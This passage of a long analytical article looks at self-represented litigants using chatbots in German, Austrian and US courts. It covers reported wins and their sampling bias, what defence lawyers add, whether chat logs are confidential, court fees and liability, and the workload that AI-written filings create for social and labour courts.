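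Supporters of chatbots can also argue that free advice centres and duty lawyers may not be available when a defendant needs them. England has duty solicitors who help unrepresented defendants at the magistrates' courts, but Germany has no general equivalent for minor charges in the local court. German defence lawyers run emergency phone lines, but mainly for people who have been arrested. Advice centres vary by city, and many concentrate on debt, tenancy or benefits. A half-hour appointment next month would help, but not with the many small questions that come up before then.

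Some German judges accept part of this. NRV (2026), a statement from the social-law group of a German judges' association, describes chatbots as a sensible aid for people who struggle to present the facts and their circumstances correctly, for instance because of language difficulties. This is a modest use, but it matters in a benefit case, where the most useful thing a person can write may be a clear account of when he started work and when he told the agency.

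The judges are much less positive about legal advice. According to NRV, common chatbots usually get complex social law wrong and give advice that does more harm than good. For example, when someone asks for an urgent court application over unemployment benefit, a chatbot often leaves out that the person must first formally register as unemployed, or it recommends the urgent application before the person has applied to the benefits office.

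These examples weaken the claim that imperfect help is always better than none. Someone who follows such advice can lose time and money without taking the step that would have secured the benefit. The claim is strongest where doing nothing would be disastrous and the right step is simple. A chatbot that gets someone to object to a penal order in time has helped them, even if it can explain little else about criminal procedure.

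Many people who want wider access to justice see a role for both chatbots and lawyers. OregonLawHelp, a US legal-information site, suggests tasks for a chatbot, such as writing a polite offer to a debt collector, and directs readers to free or low-cost lawyers when they need legal advice. It warns that chatbots sometimes cite sources that do not exist. It also advises against using every argument a chatbot suggests, since judges want the strongest point. Hinz's long motion, with its series of alleged violations, is close to what the site advises against.

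Courts have also begun to build help for people without lawyers. Marcus describes a chatbot that the Alaska Court System is developing for people who represent themselves in probate cases, and workshops where the legal charity Public Counsel has taught self-represented people to use AI. In April 2026 the local court in Leipzig joined a national pilot of online civil proceedings. Amtsgericht Leipzig's *Der Zugang zum Recht wird so einfach wie noch nie* (2026) explains that anyone can use a simple digital procedure there to claim up to €10,000 without a lawyer. The pilot covers only civil claims for money, so it offers no such route to a person accused of taking €242 by fraud.

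### Other people who gained something

The best-known American example is Lynn White, the tenant who overturned an eviction. Marcus, drawing on White's 2025 interview with NBC News, reports that White had fallen behind on payments for her mobile home in Long Beach, California, and could not afford a lawyer. A court-appointed lawyer lost her first case. She then handled the appeal herself, using ChatGPT and Perplexity to examine the judge's decisions, look for case law and draft her responses. "It was like having God up there responding to my questions," she told NBC. Her win saved her more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent.

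White's case may show only that a chatbot is better than nothing, even though she succeeded where a lawyer had failed. The lawyer argued the original case, while White argued on appeal that the judge had got it wrong. An error by the judge may have given her a good appeal that the lawyer never had the chance to argue.

A Dutch man worked as a buyer for a company that furnishes dental and veterinary practices. He objected when a restructuring in 2024 changed his role, and he lost his job. ChatGPT told him he was owed €50,000 on top of the statutory payment for dismissed workers, and he argued for that amount in court, according to DutchReview's *Dutchman tried to use ChatGPT to argue for €50,000 extra in court*, an English-language retelling of a report by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. The court in Utrecht found the employer seriously to blame and awarded him €5,000 in compensation, plus the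 statutory payment of €6,400.

The chatbot may have encouraged him to ask for compensation he would otherwise have missed, and €5,000 is a lot of money to most employees. However, the judge refused to rely on its calculation because nobody could explain it, and the award was a tenth of the claim. Dutch law entitled him to the statutory payment anyway. DutchReview does not say whether he also had a lawyer, so he may not have used the chatbot to replace one, only to work out his claim.

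Amr Abouelmagd, a father in a cross-border custody dispute, got as far as the US Supreme Court without a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes how he used ChatGPT, along with advice from friends and court clerks, to help write his many motions and objections. In December 2025 Justice Sonia Sotomayor issued an order in his favour, though it looked like one of the justices' routine denials of long-shot emergency requests, and his former wife had no lawyer either. Still, he kept up with a case that went from a federal court in Brooklyn to the Supreme Court, which many people could not do unaided.

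Richard Hoffmann, a 42-year-old New Yorker suing his former employer, told the Staten Island Advance that five days of work with AI had replaced months of work and several lawyers. His account suggests how much time a chatbot can save. Marcus reports that Hoffmann believed he could "checkmate" the case but gives no result, so it should not be counted as a win.

### Why the reported wins are a biased sample

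The public hears about a much larger share of the cases people win with a chatbot than of the cases they lose. People who win tell their friends and sometimes a journalist, and "man beats court with ChatGPT" is a good headline. Someone who files a chatbot's letter and loses in the ordinary way usually has no reason to call a newspaper.

Success stories can make a chatbot seem useful even when it has no effect. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 5% chance of winning their case, and using a chatbot doesn't change that chance. About 500 of them will still win. Many will sincerely credit the chatbot, and journalists could publish stories about them for a year.

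The number of users is unknown, but it is probably large. In Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, the American law firm Fisher Phillips counts a 49% rise in one year in employment lawsuits filed without a lawyer. Another firm, Seyfarth Shaw, found that federal housing-discrimination suits of this kind rose by 69% in the first nine months of 2025. Both firms defend companies against such claims, and neither figure separates chatbot users from everyone else. Even so, the few winners reported in the press are a tiny number compared with this growth.

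Some losses do become news, particularly when a judge punishes someone. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* found more than a dozen American lawsuits against employers in which judges had warned or penalised self-represented workers over false or misstated precedents in AI-written briefs. The pensioner in Horb, who tried to save a lawyer's fee and ended up with a penalty, made the local paper for much the same reason. These reports are also a biased sample, because they leave out chatbot users who did fine or lost without publicity.

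The wins also need to be compared with outcomes for similar people who never asked a chatbot. In benefit-fraud cases, avoiding a conviction is not extraordinary. *Betrug bei der Arbeitslosenunterstützung*, Milk's local report from western Germany, describes two such trials on one day at the local court in Kamen, one of them over about €900 from the employment agency. The judge acquitted one defendant and agreed to drop the case against the other once he had paid a large sum to charity. Two trials are too few to give a rate, but they show that someone in Hinz's position could hope to avoid a conviction without a 40-page or even an 18-page motion.

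## The case for having a lawyer

Defence lawyers could fairly object that Hinz spent months on the wrong part of his case. A recusal motion can only bring in a different judge. A charge over €242.34 is dropped when a prosecutor and a judge conclude it isn't worth pursuing, and a lawyer can work towards that from the first letter. The Podium Media relays experts' warnings about serious errors in AI-written legal texts. Even a chatbot that made no errors would mostly answer the question its user typed, and an accused person without legal training often doesn't know which question to ask.

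### What a lawyer does with a €242 case

A defence lawyer normally begins by asking for the file. Section 147 of the StPO lets the lawyer see all the papers that the court has, or would receive if charges were filed, although prosecutors can withhold some during the investigation. In a benefit case, the file would usually contain the agency's report, the recipient's forms and messages, the employer's confirmation of his first working day and the dates of the payments.

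These papers matter because fraud depends on what Hinz knew and when. A record of a phone call to the agency before the money arrived would give a lawyer a strong argument for dropping the case, but an unanswered letter about the overpayment would make a confident denial risky. ChatGPT could work only with what Hinz gave it, and none of the fuller press accounts mentions him seeing the file.

The usual advice is to say nothing about the accusation until the lawyer has read the file. An accused person has to give his name and address but needn't answer anything else, and a court may not hold complete silence against him. But if he answers only some questions about the alleged offence, the court may draw conclusions from his silence on the others.

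People who feel wrongly accused find this advice hard to follow because they want to explain themselves. In a fraud case, explaining can hurt their defense. Someone who writes "I saw the money but thought the office would sort it out" means it as an excuse, but he has told the prosecutor that he knew about the overpayment.

The same danger applies to anything an accused person sends to the court. German judges can read his letters aloud at trial as evidence of what he said about the charge. They generally don't treat a lawyer's argument as the client's statement unless the client adopts it. A long filing that retells the whole story can therefore commit him to details he never checked. A chatbot adds to the risk if it fills gaps in the story with plausible text and he doesn't notice. Hinz's motion seems to have dealt mainly with the judge and the procedure, so it may not have harmed him in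 this way.

After reading the file, the lawyer can call the prosecutor. Section 160b of the StPO allows prosecutors to discuss the state of a case with the people involved. Here, the lawyer would point to the small loss, the report to the agency and, if true, a clean record and prompt repayment, and then ask whether the prosecutor would drop the case under section 153. The prosecutor might want the money repaid first, or might agree to drop it only under section 153a, in return for a payment of a few hundred euros. The lawyer can find this out without the client admitting anything, and the client can then decide what to do.

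The call works best before there is a charge, and Hinz had missed that chance by the time a Leipzig court set a hearing for March 2025. His case eventually ended much as a lawyer would have tried to end it at the start, though nobody can know whether the prosecutors would have agreed earlier.

A lawyer would also have had to decide whether to challenge the judge for bias. Many would hesitate, because if the motion fails, the accused usually goes on trial before the same judge. But Hinz's motion succeeded, and a cautious lawyer might have talked him out of filing it.

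### How much of this a person can do alone

Section 147(4) of the StPO lets an accused person without a lawyer inspect the file himself. He writes to the prosecutor's office, or to the court once there is a charge, quotes the file number and asks for access or copies. The authorities can refuse if access would endanger this or another investigation, or if other people's interests outweigh his. They would struggle to justify refusing access to a file that is mostly about his own benefit claim. Paper copies normally cost 50 cents a page for the first 50 pages, so a 50-page file would cost €25.

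A chatbot could then be quite useful for explaining what the papers mean. But under section 32f of the StPO, people who receive copies from a file may not pass them on for purposes unrelated to the proceedings. Getting help with one's own defence is a related purpose, but training a company's next language model is not, so a careful user would switch off the setting that lets the company train on his chats. He would also black out other people's names.

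He can also stay silent for free, and he can propose a discontinuance in a half-page letter. The letter needs the file number, the request to discontinue under section 153, proof of repayment and a sentence saying that he isn't admitting the accusation. If the file contains his report to the agency, he can cite the page. A self-represented person would probably gain more from this letter than from 18 pages on judicial neutrality, unless the judge had given him a reason to fear bias.

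A lawyer's phone call to the prosecutor is harder to replace, because anything the accused says when he makes the call himself is his own statement, which the prosecutor can write down. He also lacks a lawyer's knowledge of what the local prosecutors usually accept for a loss of this size. A chatbot is unlikely to have it either, since most such agreements don't result in a published decision.

The Podium Media reports a concern that polished AI-written filings could make it harder for courts to tell whether people understand their own cases. A defendant who does not understand his case at all but submits fluent filings may therefore hide the difficulty that would have entitled him to appointed defence counsel.

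### Who else can read the conversation

An accused person can tell his lawyer things that he could not safely tell anyone else. Under section 203 of the Criminal Code, a lawyer who reveals a client's secrets without authority commits an offence. Section 53 of the StPO allows the lawyer to refuse to testify, and section 97 bars investigators from seizing the lawyer's correspondence with the accused. Section 148 guarantees an accused person free contact with his defence counsel, including in custody, so investigators must normally leave defence letters alone even if they find them in the client's home. The main exceptions apply when investigators suspect the lawyer of taking part in the crime.

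Chatbot companies are not on the list of confidants in section 53. Investigators can seize a phone or laptop that may contain evidence, normally with a judge's order, and can look through online accounts they reach from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in a podcast interview in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT do not have the legal privilege that conversations with a lawyer have, and that a court could force the company to produce the chats.

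German law may still protect some of these chats. In 1998 the Federal Court of Justice held that investigators may not seize notes that an accused person has recognisably made for his own defence, and that courts may not use them against his will. A chat in which someone drafts a recusal motion looks a lot like such notes. But the accused in the 1998 case had kept his papers to himself rather than sharing them with a foreign company. A chat from before the user knew of any investigation would have an even weaker claim to protection.

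American courts have already decided similar questions. In *United States v. Heppner*, Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of securities fraud, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work out how he might defend himself. He already had lawyers, but they had not asked him to do this. The FBI seized about thirty documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers argued that the documents were privileged.

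Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the argument in February 2026. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, so Heppner's exchanges with it were not between lawyer and client. Heppner also couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to keep what users typed and disclose it to the authorities. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff also refused to protect them as trial preparation, because Heppner had produced them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. He suggested that he might have ruled differently if the lawyers had told Heppner to use the chatbot.

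*Heppner* is a worse precedent for someone like Hinz than it first appears, because Heppner had lawyers and Hinz did not. The same month, in the employment case *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented woman hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. American civil procedure protects what a party prepares for litigation even without a lawyer, and the judge did not think that typing it into a chatbot waived that protection. Neither decision binds a German court, but together they suggest that someone who writes his own court papers has a better claim to privacy than someone who discusses his case with a chatbot without telling his lawyer.

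Prosecutors have also used chats unrelated to preparing a defence. In October 2025 federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting a small fire on New Year's Day that flared up again six days later as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. He denied it. The prosecutors relied partly on his ChatGPT history. Months before the first fire, he had asked for an image of a burning forest and people fleeing. On the night it started, shortly after calling the emergency services, he asked whether someone is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes.

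The prosecutors took the cigarette question as an attempt to build an innocent explanation, but a frightened person who thought he might have caused an accident could type the same words. The log doesn't show why someone asked a question, which should worry anyone accused of an offence that depends on intent. Suppose a benefit recipient asks a chatbot, "Can they punish me if I noticed the extra money but didn't report it?" He may only be curious about the law, but if he asked before he reported the money to the agency, a prosecutor who finds the question has evidence that he knew about it.

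Hinz himself faced little risk of having his chats searched. A judge should not approve a phone search over seven days of benefits if there is a less intrusive way to get the evidence, and the press accounts don't suggest that anyone looked at his chats. The risk is higher when the accusation is more serious.

Lawyers can use AI without giving up this protection. German law lets them hire outside technology companies if they bind those companies to secrecy, and the rules on privileged material then extend to the companies' staff. So a question the client types at home could be open to seizure, even though it could be confidential if a lawyer typed it into the firm's system.

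### Costs the chatbot leaves out

Hinz got his help for free and paid no fee to file his motion, but in civil and employment cases, court fees usually rise with the amount claimed.

An Austrian case from autumn 2026 shows how badly this can go. A man in Salzburg filed a largely AI-written claim in the labour and social court, the newspaper Salzburger Nachrichten reported, citing the civil judge Sofia Wörgetter. Filing it made him liable for several thousand euros in court fees, which the chatbot had not mentioned, according to *KI-Klage in Salzburg* (Januschewsky, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the newspaper report. In Austria, employment claims are free of court fees only up to €2,500. Above that, the fee rises with the size of the claim and is due on filing, whoever wins. The loser normally has to pay the other side's lawyers as well.

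Januschewsky guesses that the chatbot put in a high figure because it reads well, but the man may have chosen the sum himself. Who chose it hardly affects the bill. A lawyer would have told him about the fee before filing, if only to avoid a complaint about a surprise bill. The same blog recounts a case from Salzburg's Chamber of Labour, which represents employees. A hotel worker had an AI write a letter of resignation with immediate effect, and the chamber put her loss at €4,000.

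There are signs of the same problem in Germany. *Klagen vor Arbeitsgerichten*, an October 2026 report in the Stuttgarter Nachrichten, describes AI as driving labour court claimants into a cost trap, as the courts receive more and more claims and take longer over them. The German fee scales show how such a trap can work. The following figures assume a case that goes to judgment at first instance under the fees in force since June 2025.

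| Amount claimed | Court fee | Own lawyer, including tax |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €341 | €1,078 |
| €10,000 | €566 | €1,964 |
| €50,000 | €1,276 | €4,061 |

Suppose a worker is owed a bonus of €5,000 and a chatbot persuades him to sue for €50,000. The judge awards him €5,000. Because he lost nine-tenths of his claim, he would normally pay nine-tenths of the court fee, or €1,148, which is nearly a quarter of his bonus. If he had sued for only the €5,000, the employer would have paid the whole court fee of €341.

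The figures in the last column can be a nastier surprise. In most German civil cases the loser pays the winner's lawyer, but section 12a of the Labour Courts Act (*Arbeitsgerichtsgesetz*) removes the winner's right to recover those fees at first instance. *Überprüfung der Kostentragungsregelung in § 12a des Arbeitsgerichtsgesetzes* (2025), the federal government's reply to a question from members of parliament, sets out this rule. A worker who hires a lawyer over a €5,000 bonus and wins everything still pays about €1,078. If a chatbot tells him that the employer will have to pay his lawyer, which is correct for most other German courts, he'll find out about this cost too late.

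But section 12a is also a reason to go without a lawyer. The members of parliament who asked the question complained that the rule mainly hurts employees who sue. For a worker who represents himself, though, it removes the largest risk, because he doesn't have to pay the employer's lawyer if he loses at first instance. German labour courts also don't charge their fee in advance, and they waive it if the parties settle in court. The Salzburg claimant would have been in much less trouble under the German rules.

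The expensive mistakes are different in a criminal case. An accused person pays court costs only if he is convicted, but objecting to a modest penal order without a good reason can leave him with a heavier fine. Schwarzwälder Bote warned in its headline about the pensioner in Horb that using AI as a lawyer can get expensive. But his penalty alone doesn't show that using AI cost him anything, because a lawyer might have got him the same result and charged a fee as well.

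### Who may give legal advice

German law restricts who may advise other people on their legal problems. The Legal Services Act (*Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz*) defines a legal service as any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. Outside court, only people with permission may provide one, mainly lawyers and certain registered services such as debt collectors, though friends and relatives may help if they don't charge. In criminal court, only lawyers and law professors may act as defence counsel under the Code of Criminal Procedure (StPO), unless the court allows someone else.

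These rules apply to the person or company giving the advice, so Hinz broke none of them by asking ChatGPT. Whether OpenAI may legally give such advice is less clear, and the closest German precedent is about a much simpler product.

Smartlaw, a website run by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, asks customers a series of questions and assembles a contract from prepared text. The bar association in Hamburg sued to stop it. A court in Cologne sided with the bar in 2019, the appeal court reversed that decision, and in September 2021 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for the publisher. The federal court compared Smartlaw to a book of contract forms. It reasoned that the publisher had written the questions and text for situations many customers share, so it was not acting in any one customer's specific affairs. The court also thought customers do not expect such a program to examine their individual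 case.

OpenAI could use most of this reasoning. It trains one model for everyone and knows nothing about a particular user's dispute until he types it in. But Smartlaw could produce only combinations that a person had prepared in advance, whereas ChatGPT takes in an account of what a man told the employment agency in a certain week and produces an argument about his case. Its users plainly expect it to deal with their own cases, and Hinz used it for months on that basis. The judgment therefore protects a chatbot provider less than it might seem to, although a court could still find that a company that only supplies a general tool isn't performing a legal service.

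OpenAI tells users in its terms of use not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. Its October 2025 usage policies also forbid using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering legal questions, but the company replied that nothing had changed and that the chatbot would continue to help people understand legal information.

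This arrangement is somewhat uncomfortable because ChatGPT will draft a full recusal motion on request, but under its terms users shouldn't rely on it as they would on a lawyer. Lawyers can fairly point out that they can't practise under such terms.

### Who pays when the advice is wrong

A client who loses money because of a lawyer's mistake can claim it back from the lawyer. German lawyers must carry insurance of at least €250,000 per claim, so someone can usually pay. The client still has to prove that good advice would have led to a better result, which is difficult in a criminal case that might have ended in a conviction anyway.

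German courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their AI systems produce. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a note by the international law firm DLA Piper, describes a decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm about a medical practice whose website chatbot gave consumers misleading information. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the practice liable.

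The Munich Regional Court took a similar view of Google, whose AI-written search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Moody (2026) reports in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the court issued a temporary injunction and treated the summaries, unlike ordinary search results, as Google's own content.

Under both decisions, a company can't avoid responsibility for a statement by blaming its AI. But they would be of little help to a user who lost a court case after bad advice from ChatGPT, because his claim would be of a different kind. The Munich case protected businesses from false statements about them, and the Hamm case concerned a commercial practice that had misled consumers. The user would have to show that OpenAI owed him correct legal advice, even though its terms told him not to rely on it. German consumer law prevents a company from using its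 standard terms to exclude liability for gross negligence, but ordinary errors by a language model widely known to be fallible are unlikely to count as gross negligence.

New European product liability rules cover software, and member states must apply them to products sold from 9 December 2026. The rules compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a fine or a missed payment.

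In the American suit that tests the question most directly, the plaintiff is a ChatGPT user's opponent. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. It had settled a disability claim with Graciela Dela Torre. According to the insurer, she later showed ChatGPT an email from her lawyer and took the answer as confirmation that the lawyer was misleading her. She dismissed the lawyer and tried to reopen the settled case with dozens of filings that ChatGPT had helped her write.

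Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the court process and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI has called the complaint meritless. To win, the insurer has to show that producing text for anyone who asks amounts to practising law, and that OpenAI shares the blame for the filings with Dela Torre, who signed them. A complete victory would compensate Nippon for its legal bills but give nothing to Dela Torre, who by the insurer's own account gave up her lawyer because of what the chatbot told her.

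### The lawyers' own interest

Lawyers earn money when people hire them, so they unsurprisingly recommend it. The Hamburg bar spent years trying to stop a website that sells cheap contracts. When lawyers complain to journalists about clients who bring AI-written documents, the burden is real, because somebody has to check the false information, but these clients also want to pay for less of their lawyers' time.

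This suspicion has less force in a case like Hinz's. Few lawyers depend on fees of about €862 for defending people in cases involving €242. Hinz says he couldn't have paid anyway, so no lawyer lost a fee to the chatbot. Lawyers have a much greater conflict of interest over contracts, dismissals and other work for clients who can pay.

Lawyers also make the mistake they criticise chatbot users for. In 2023 a New York court ordered two lawyers to pay $5,000 over rulings that ChatGPT had invented (The Decoder, *Court rules against lawyers in unprecedented ChatGPT malpractice case*, 2023). The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but said lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. The German Federal Bar (*Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer*) gave its members similar guidance in December 2024.

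Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZN 339/26* (2026), a decision of 30 September by Germany's Federal Labour Court, concerned a lawyer's request for permission to appeal that contained fabricated citations. The law requires a lawyer for such a request. According to Albrecht (2026), in *BAG*, a post on a German technology law site, the court held that such a document does not meet that requirement and rejected the request as inadmissible. German courts have long expected a lawyer who signs a filing to have examined the case personally. A client whose lawyer signs text that nobody has checked gets little more than Hinz got from ChatGPT for free.

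The decision is embarrassing for the profession, but the client can seek compensation from the lawyer and the lawyer's insurer if the appeal had good prospects. Hinz's motion also contained fabricated citations, and if he had lost his case because of them, he would probably have had nobody to claim from.

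## The courts' complaint about filings written with AI

Hinz paid nothing to file his motion, but someone at the Leipzig court had to read at least 18 pages, discover that some of the cited rulings did not exist and work out what he was accusing the judge of. A judge can accept that a chatbot helps the person who uses it and still object to the overall effect, because everyone with a case waits longer if many people send in long, weak filings.

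Most of the German complaints come from the social courts (*Sozialgerichte*), which hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance, and from the labour courts. The judges are probably right that AI has added to their work, but nobody knows by how much because AI-written filings aren't counted.

### Why cheap writing is expensive for a court

Before chatbots, the work of writing a 40-page court filing put most people off. A chatbot can now produce one in minutes, but the court's work in handling it has hardly changed. Germany's constitution gives the parties a right to be heard, so judges have to take note of what they submit. NRV points out that this includes AI-written submissions, which are often only partly relevant and sometimes contain invented material.

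At two minutes a page, an 18-page motion takes 36 minutes to read and a 300-page filing takes ten hours. Checking the law takes more time. A fabricated citation can take longer to check than a real one, because a judge who can't find a ruling in one database has to look elsewhere before concluding that it doesn't exist. The other side then gets a copy and replies, and the user can paste that reply into the chatbot and send an answer the same evening.

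Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Judges at the court, which is in the Ruhr area, describe long filings whose legal arguments are too general or have little to do with the facts. People copy stock accusations without adapting them, and they request access to the file or an urgent order without reason. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Warum die KI dem Sozialgericht Aurich Mehrarbeit macht* describes much the same problems at a court in the far north-west, where suits apparently written with AI are often long but have little substance.

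Needless urgent applications do the most harm to other people because judges have to handle them first, which delays ordinary suits. An urgent application asks for a provisional order before the court decides the main case. In Gelsenkirchen, an urgent case took about 0.8 months in 2025, while an ordinary suit took 12.5 months.

The social courts are also unusually exposed to AI-written filings because they charge benefit claimants nothing, and a claimant who loses doesn't have to pay the authority's costs. Lawmakers wanted poor people to be able to sue. But when writing and suing are both free, only the claimant's judgement can keep him from filing a hopeless case, and a chatbot may have told him the case is strong.

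### The German figures for 2025 and 2026

In an August interview with Rath (2026, *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen*), Christine Fuchsloch, the president of the Federal Social Court, warned that AI had caused a massive rise in urgent cases and that the justice system could become blocked. She was speaking for the lower courts, since urgent cases go no further than the regional social courts.

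ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) gives figures for a social court in the Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein area, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Warum KI eine Klagewelle in Sachen Bürgergeld befeuert* for the social courts of Baden-Württemberg, and SWP's *57 Prozent mehr Verfahren* for the labour court in Reutlingen, south of Stuttgart. Sell's social-policy blog post *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) gives national figures for disputes with job centres, the offices that pay basic income support to people who don't have enough to live on. The post is about a report that welfare-rights groups and a lawyers' association presented in September.

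| Courts | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-centre disputes, all Germany | January–July 2026, against the same months of 2025 | Urgent cases +125%, suits +19%, objections to the job centre +31% | Sell |
| Social court, Gelsenkirchen | 2025, against 2024 | Urgent cases +41.6% (474 to 671), all cases +15.3% | Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen |
| Social courts, Baden-Württemberg | Reported July 2026 | Urgent cases up almost 60% | Stuttgarter Zeitung |
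| One social court, Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein area | Reported September 2026 | Urgent cases more than doubled in a year | ntv |
| Labour court, Reutlingen | Reported October 2026 | All cases +57% | SWP |

These percentages cover all cases, whether or not the filings were written with AI. The Gelsenkirchen court acknowledges that people almost never label AI-written filings, so its estimate is based on its judges' experience. The judges believe that a considerable share of the filings in basic-income cases were written at least partly with AI, especially those from people without lawyers. They see little of it in pension disputes.

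Members of parliament asked the federal government for figures for each branch of the courts. In its answer of 18 May, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the government said it had no systematic surveys and no reliable numbers showing a recent increase.

Judges' experience is also a skewed guide to the quality of AI-written filings. A judge will easily recognise that AI wrote 30 pages of bullet points with an invented ruling, but probably won't notice it in a clear one-page letter that someone wrote with the same program and then corrected. Judges therefore don't count many of the good filings as AI-written, much as press stories about winners leave out the people who lost.

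ntv's *KI macht Sozialgerichten zu schaffen* (2026) reports that AI is only one of several reasons for the rise in suits in Bavaria. The report that Sell discusses suggests growing financial pressure on people with low incomes as a possible cause. A reform of basic income support, with stricter penalties and closer checks on savings and rent, took effect on 1 July 2026, and the Gelsenkirchen court expected it to bring more cases. The reform can't explain much of the national increase, though, because only one of the seven months counted came after it took effect.

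If urgent cases had grown only as fast as objections nationally, the courts would have received 131 for every 100 a year earlier, but they received 225. So about three-quarters of the increase needs an explanation other than a general rise in disputes. Chatbots are an obvious candidate, since the judges in NRV have seen them recommend urgent applications too early. But harsher decisions by the job centres would have a similar effect, because someone who has lost his whole benefit can't wait a year for a judgment.

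The Gelsenkirchen court received more cases in some years before ChatGPT than it did in 2025. It had 10,731 new cases in 2019 and 7,653 in 2025, and its 671 urgent cases in 2025 were fewer than the 814 it received in 2017. However, it may have had more judges in those earlier years, and a case with a 100-page filing is more work than one with a two-page letter. The number of urgent cases probably passed its earlier level in 2026. Just over three-quarters of the court's urgent cases concern basic income support, and if those followed the national trend, the court would be heading for about 1,300 urgent cases a year.

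Legal aid spending in Gelsenkirchen also supports the judges. It barely rose between 2024 and 2025, from €749,074 to €750,647, while new cases rose by 15%. We would expect this if most of the extra cases came from people without lawyers, but courts often pay legal aid only when a case ends, so spending may lag behind the rise in cases.

The 57% rise in Reutlingen is poor evidence about AI. Judges there notice more AI-written filings, but the local newspaper also reports a crisis mood in the region in its headline. A dismissed worker in Germany normally has only three weeks to sue, so layoffs reach the labour courts quickly. In *100 Jahre Arbeitsgerichtsgesetz*, an editorial in a labour-law journal, Roloff (2026) attributes the growing number of cases to upheaval in industry. He complains separately that each case now has more pages and more motions, many of them drafted by language models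 and sent in unchecked.

Christian Löffler, who chairs the judges' association of Saxony-Anhalt, also complains about length. "It cannot be that AI-generated filings with hundreds of pages paralyse us," he told the Mitteldeutsche Zeitung, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sachsen-Anhalts Richterbund will KI-generierte Schriftsätze von Bürgern mit KI kontern* (2026). He was referring to filings by people who challenge decisions by public authorities without a lawyer. A few such filings could take up much of a judge's week, so his complaint can be justified even if they are rare.

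### Criminal courts are different

The federal government had no figures for the criminal courts either, and there is reason to doubt that they would resemble those from the social courts. Anyone can start a case in a social court, but a criminal case needs a prosecutor to bring a charge, so chatbots can't increase the number of defendants.

AI can still create work in criminal justice. More people may object to penal orders, and people like Hinz may file long motions where they would once have turned up and said little. Anyone can also report a supposed crime to prosecutors for free, and a chatbot will help write the report. If AI is having an effect, there should be more objections, motions per case and complaints to prosecutors.

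### Invented rulings from lawyers and from laypeople

Until recently, a fabricated citation embarrassed a German lawyer but had no effect on the case. Schebitz (2026) explains in *KI-Halluzinationen im Schriftsatz* that German courts have to find and apply the law themselves, so they can ignore a ruling that doesn't exist, and that neither the civil procedure code nor the rules of the profession expressly provide a penalty. In July 2025 the local court in Cologne rebuked a lawyer in a family case for citing invented sources, told the lawyer not to do it again, and then decided the case as usual.

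The Federal Labour Court went further in September 2026, when it rejected a lawyer's request for permission to appeal as inadmissible. The Federal Court of Justice has so far been more cautious. According to Schebitz, it has hinted at doubts about AI-assisted grounds for an appeal on points of law (*Revision*). This is not binding, but lawyers who send that court unchecked text now risk their clients' appeals.

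The Federal Labour Court relied on the rule that a request for permission to appeal needs a lawyer. No such rule applied to Hinz, so invented rulings alone could not make his motion inadmissible.

Courts therefore treat laypeople more gently on this point, but only up to a certain level of appeal. If the Leipzig court had convicted Hinz, he could normally have lodged an ordinary appeal himself, without giving reasons. For an appeal on points of law, section 345 of the StPO would have required a lawyer to sign the grounds or the court registry to record them. The courts have long rejected such grounds when the lawyer signed without taking responsibility for the content, so a lawyer's signature alone on a chatbot's draft would not have been enough.

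### Proposed remedies

Löffler wants professional AI tools for judges. The justice ministers of the German states are sympathetic, at least for civil courts. In the Justizministerkonferenz's *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026), they argue that AI can organise a file and set the parties' arguments side by side. Courts already use some AI, mostly for other purposes. One example the federal government gives is JANO, a tool from Hesse and Baden-Württemberg that anonymises judgments and has been in live use in civil courts since December 2025. Lower Saxony's MAKI project, meant to help analyse files and filings in mass litigation, is closer to what Löffler wants.

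A summary produced by such tools can leave out the one sentence that matters. Hinz's motion may have succeeded because of a single incident in a long text, and a program that condensed it to "alleges bias and due process violations" would have left out that incident. Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte (2026), a paper by the heads of Germany's higher regional courts, lists invented output and people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion among the general risks of AI. Roloff insists that a judge must still read the whole filing thoroughly, even if AI wrote it. If he is right, the tools will save time on research and sorting, but not on the reading that judges complain about most.

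Roloff would also consider page limits, which he notes the European Court of Human Rights has accepted. A limit would be easy to meet, since the same chatbot can cut 40 pages to five, and the shorter version would probably serve its author better. But a strict limit could do harm in cases with many relevant facts. An accused person who challenges a judge must state all his grounds at once, so the limit could force him to leave out a good one. People could also get around a limit by splitting the text into several filings.

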